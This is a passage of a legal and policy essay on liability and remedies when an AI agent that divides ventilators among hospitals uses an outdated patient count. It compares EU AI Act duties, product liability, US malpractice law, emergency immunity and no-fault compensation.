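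Under *Article 86*, anyone whose health, safety or rights suffer from a decision based on an Annex III system can demand a "clear and meaningful" explanation from the organisation that made the decision. The explanation must cover the system's part in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. Saying only that the AI recommended it and a doctor agreed would not be enough. Article 86 does not give patients a right to a new decision, so they would still need somewhere to appeal.

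### Whether dividing stock is covered

All of this assumes that the agent is high-risk. An agent that chooses between patients very probably is. The hub's agent chooses between hospitals, so its status is much less clear.

Point 5(a) is about the eligibility of "natural persons" (human beings) and the services they receive. The European Commission gives a system that assesses companies' reimbursement claims as an example outside it. By the same logic, an agent that compares requests from three hospitals isn't assessing any person's eligibility.

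Point 5(d) offers a better argument for coverage. The draft classes a system as high-risk if it recommends where to send staff to contain a wildfire, even though people make the final decision. It exempts a system that only interprets weather data to help commanders position crews beforehand. A system that plans ventilator shipments leaving within 20 minutes looks more like the first. But point 5(d) covers the dispatch of emergency *services*, such as ambulances, so it may not cover ventilators, which are equipment.

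An agent that sees only stock levels and patient counts probably isn't covered, though nobody can be sure. That could change if it also read individual patients' records to judge how badly each hospital needed machines, or if its output fed a triage agent at C, since the two might then count as one system.

This would be an odd distinction. A long list of duties would apply to an agent that chose which of C's patients got the fifth ventilator, but not to the agent that decided C would have five ventilators instead of seven. The Commission could fix this with one example in the final guidelines. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance company's guide, reports that the Commission promised the guidelines by the end of 2026. They don't seem to have been published as of early December.

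### Dates and the emergency exception

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them, mainly because developers lacked technical standards to follow. One standard had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in preparation, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the main high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices.

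Systems already in use on the starting date don't have to meet the duties until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. The regulation sets the 2030 deadline in its paragraph on existing systems, although the law firm Cooley lists it as the deadline for public authorities' systems in general. A public hospital that installed a triage agent in November 2027 could therefore have nearly three years to comply. If the installation came a month later and was the first use of that type of agent in the EU, the hospital would have to comply at once. This gives hospitals an incentive to rush, which is how Stanford's vaccine formula went wrong.

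The postponement did not cover Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. A patient who demanded an explanation today could expect a dispute over whether the right applies yet.

The same regulation softened the general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The regulation also allows organisations, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias when no other data will do. This should make it easier to compare outcomes between groups of patients.

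High-risk systems normally need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before use. In a crisis, a national regulator may be able to authorise a system before the assessment is finished, because *Article 46* (reproduced by RGPD) allows this for exceptional reasons that include protecting life and health. The authorisation is temporary, and the developer must complete the assessment without undue delay.

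This is narrower than a general emergency waiver because the regulator must still conclude that the system meets the requirements, including those on logging and oversight. In these cases, an organisation may be exempt from sending its rights assessment to the regulator, but it must still do one.

Civil protection authorities also have a faster route, which The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.46* summarises. In an urgent case, they can start using a system first and request authorisation during or after use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the system's results and outputs. Discarding them makes sense for surveillance, where nobody should benefit from an illegal search, but in rationing it could destroy evidence a bereaved family needs. If national law allows it, a regulator that refuses would do well to order the hub to stop using the outputs but keep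 a sealed copy for any inquiry.

### Suing in Europe

The AI Act sets fines but doesn't provide compensation. A family in the EU seeking compensation would look first to the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. If a country misses the deadline, a family there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, because EU directives don't directly bind private parties.

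The directive covers software, including AI systems. A manufacturer must pay for death or injury caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A disaster allocation agent that treats a six-hour-old count as current could well be defective.

The developer would probably blame the officer. That may help it recover some of the money from the hub, but it can't pay the family less just because someone else also contributed to the harm. For the family, this rule is a good solution to the problem of the moral crumple zone.

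Proof also becomes easier. If the family presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. But disclosure about the software won't help with the hardest part of this family's case, which is that C was five machines short even with the right count.

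The logs may also be gone by the time the family sues. The family has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and who was responsible, but the AI Act requires logs to be kept for only six months. After that, a hub could legally delete the record of the nine-second approval, unless other rules required it to keep the record longer.

A developer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although countries can limit this defence. It wouldn't work here because outdated data is a well-known hazard. It might protect the developer of the agent that reacted to the format of a bed report, so the responsibility gap could reappear in law for the cases that worried Matthias.

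National law governs claims against the hub, the hospital or the officer, and the claimant usually has to prove fault. The Commission proposed common rules to help people prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The hub may also have the developer's duties under the AI Act. It takes them on if it built the agent by giving a general-purpose system instructions and a purpose that the Act classes as high-risk. The company that supplied that system must then help, for example by disclosing known limitations, unless it had clearly specified that the system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. An agency should read the supplier's terms before it builds an agent.

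### Suing in the United States

American patients usually sue for malpractice, and must prove that a clinician fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the harm. Malpractice law fits the ventilator case badly because the doctors at C did what they could with five machines, and the officer at the hub was not the patient's doctor. An ordinary negligence claim against the hub fits better, but if a government runs the hub, the family may face the immunity that governments keep for many policy decisions.

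Courts generally require the family to show that the mistake more likely than not caused the death, and a lost chance of 17% falls well short of that. Some states allow claims for the lost chance itself, in which case the family might receive about 17% of the usual damages. If C's ranking shows that the patient was next in line, the lost chance rises to 60% and an ordinary claim could succeed.

A product liability claim against the developer would raise the question of whether an AI agent is a product, since American courts have often treated software as a service, though that may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims over a chatbot app to go ahead. But a consumer chatbot is very different from a tool for a government warehouse, where the developer could argue that it had warned a professional buyer.

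Federal regulation leaves much of the gap open. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under it required hospitals, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The health department said this requirement did not cover tools for managing inventory or supply chains. The rule therefore probably wouldn't cover the hub's agent either, and the failure at C wasn't discrimination anyway.

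The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision software as a medical device. Federal law exempts software for clinicians if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Urgent decisions are a poor fit for the exemption because a clinician may have no time for that review. The same triage agent could therefore count as a device in a surge but not in a quiet clinic. An agent that divides stock among hospitals probably isn't a device, because it doesn't recommend treatment for any patient.

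The best American evidence about AI and access to care comes from insurance. Patients have sued UnitedHealth Group, alleging that it used an AI program to deny necessary care after hospital stays and that the program had a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Diane Hoffmann, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, notes that a federal court ordered the company in March 2026 to disclose the program's error rates. The 90% figure may be misleading, since people tend to appeal when they have a strong case. If 100 of 10,000 denials are appealed and 90 are reversed, at least 90 denials were wrong, but nobody knows how many of the other 9,900 were. The order shows that a lawsuit can lead a court to require disclosure before anyone wins the case. The patients had no other way to get the error rates.

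### Immunity that reaches further than compensation

In a declared emergency, the law may bar many of these claims. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the US health secretary protect people and organisations from lawsuits over the use of emergency products such as vaccines, drugs and ventilators. The protection covers those who make or distribute the products and those who plan distribution programmes. The hub would probably qualify, and so might a developer that supplied it with technical help. In December 2024 the health department extended its COVID-19 declaration to the end of 2029.

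Without legal immunity, a company may refuse to supply an untested vaccine, or a volunteer to run a ventilator, because one mistake could ruin them. Congress therefore made an exception only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and set a very high bar for it. The exception doesn't cover carelessness, such as releasing a plan after nine seconds.

In exchange, Congress created a compensation programme that doesn't require proof of fault. It pays for serious injuries and deaths that result directly from the use of a protected product, so it wouldn't cover the patient at C, who died because no ventilator was available.

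Whether immunity has the same limit is disputed. In a 2020 declaration, the health department said that withholding a scarce product from one person to give it to another can fall within the Act's protection. Many courts have been reluctant to extend the Act to failures to treat, but a deliberate allocation under a written plan is the clearest case for doing so. If a court accepted the department's view, the family could lose the right to sue and still not qualify for compensation. Patients denied care under rationing are the most exposed to this gap.

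Even those who qualify must normally apply within a year, and by 2025 the programme had paid only a few dozen of more than 13,000 COVID-19 claims.

State laws can make it harder to hold anyone responsible when an allocation goes wrong. In April 2020 New York gave hospitals broad immunity, except for gross negligence and recklessness. But the law said that decisions resulting from a shortage of resources or staff would not count as either. The state narrowed the law that summer and repealed it a year after passing it.

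None of these laws was written with agents in mind, which affects incentives. A nurse who makes a mistake in a crisis is doing her best in conditions she didn't choose, whereas the developer and the hub made their most important choices months earlier, in ordinary times. A sensible reform would keep immunity for decisions made under pressure and remove it for failures to test the agent beforehand or warn about its known faults. The PREP Act also covers only declared health threats, so after an earthquake the hub would probably have to rely on state law.

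### Remedies that don't depend on a lawsuit

| Remedy | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fast appeal | A chance to change the decision before it does harm | Someone has to notice the mistake in time |
| Named accountable officer | A person who must explain what happened | The post creates a scapegoat if its holder can't change or stop the agent |
| Incident reporting | Protection for later patients | It gives this family nothing |
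| No-fault compensation | Money without proof of carelessness | Existing schemes can exclude rationing |

Of these, only an appeal could have saved the patient. Hospital C could have made one, but the patient couldn't, because nobody at a bedside knows how a warehouse 50 miles away is dividing its stock. If the software had sent all three hospitals the plan with the figures behind it, someone at C might have seen "8 patients, counted 02:00" and objected before the truck was loaded. The officer released the plan at 08:02 and the truck left at 08:20, so allowing ten minutes for objections would not have delayed it. C's staff might have been too busy to read the plan, so sending it should supplement the officer's phone call, not replace it.

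The accountable officer should be senior to the person who releases the orders. The officer needs the power to pause the agent, change its screens and call in more staff; otherwise, they would just be a more senior person to blame for failures they could not prevent. Hoffmann proposes that health agencies decide whether AI should make a particular decision at all before they consider safeguards, and that they consult the public about high-impact uses. The person who signs off on using AI would be a good choice for the post, because everything that follows depends on that decision.

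Incident reports take little effort and are useful, especially when one agent serves many hubs. If a patient dies because the agent relied on an outdated count, and the hub reports it that day, the developer can warn the other hubs. Staff will report more honestly if a report can't be used to punish them for an ordinary mistake, but that protection shouldn't keep the facts from the patient's family.

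No-fault compensation suits AI rationing better than lawsuits do, because it avoids the argument about which of five parties was to blame, but it needs careful drafting. New Zealand's scheme, one of the best known, compensates people for injuries from medical treatment without proof of fault. Its law excludes injuries due solely to a decision about allocating resources. Without that exclusion, everyone on a waiting list could claim, but copying it for AI rationing would encourage the hub to describe its mistake as an allocation decision.

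Under a better rule, the scheme would compensate families if the protocol, applied to the right facts, would have given the patient a better chance, but not merely because there were too few ventilators.

Because the count was out of date, hospital C received two fewer ventilators than it should have. If the hospital ranked its patients, the families of the sixth and seventh in line should be compensated. If it drew lots, nobody can tell which patients would have received the two ventilators. In that case, if all seven patients who went without died, the scheme could pay each family 17% of a full award, for a total of 1.2 awards. That matches the harm, because two more ventilators, at a 60% survival rate, would have saved 1.2 of C's patients on average. The hub and the developer should fund the payments, so that both have a reason to display the age of the data.
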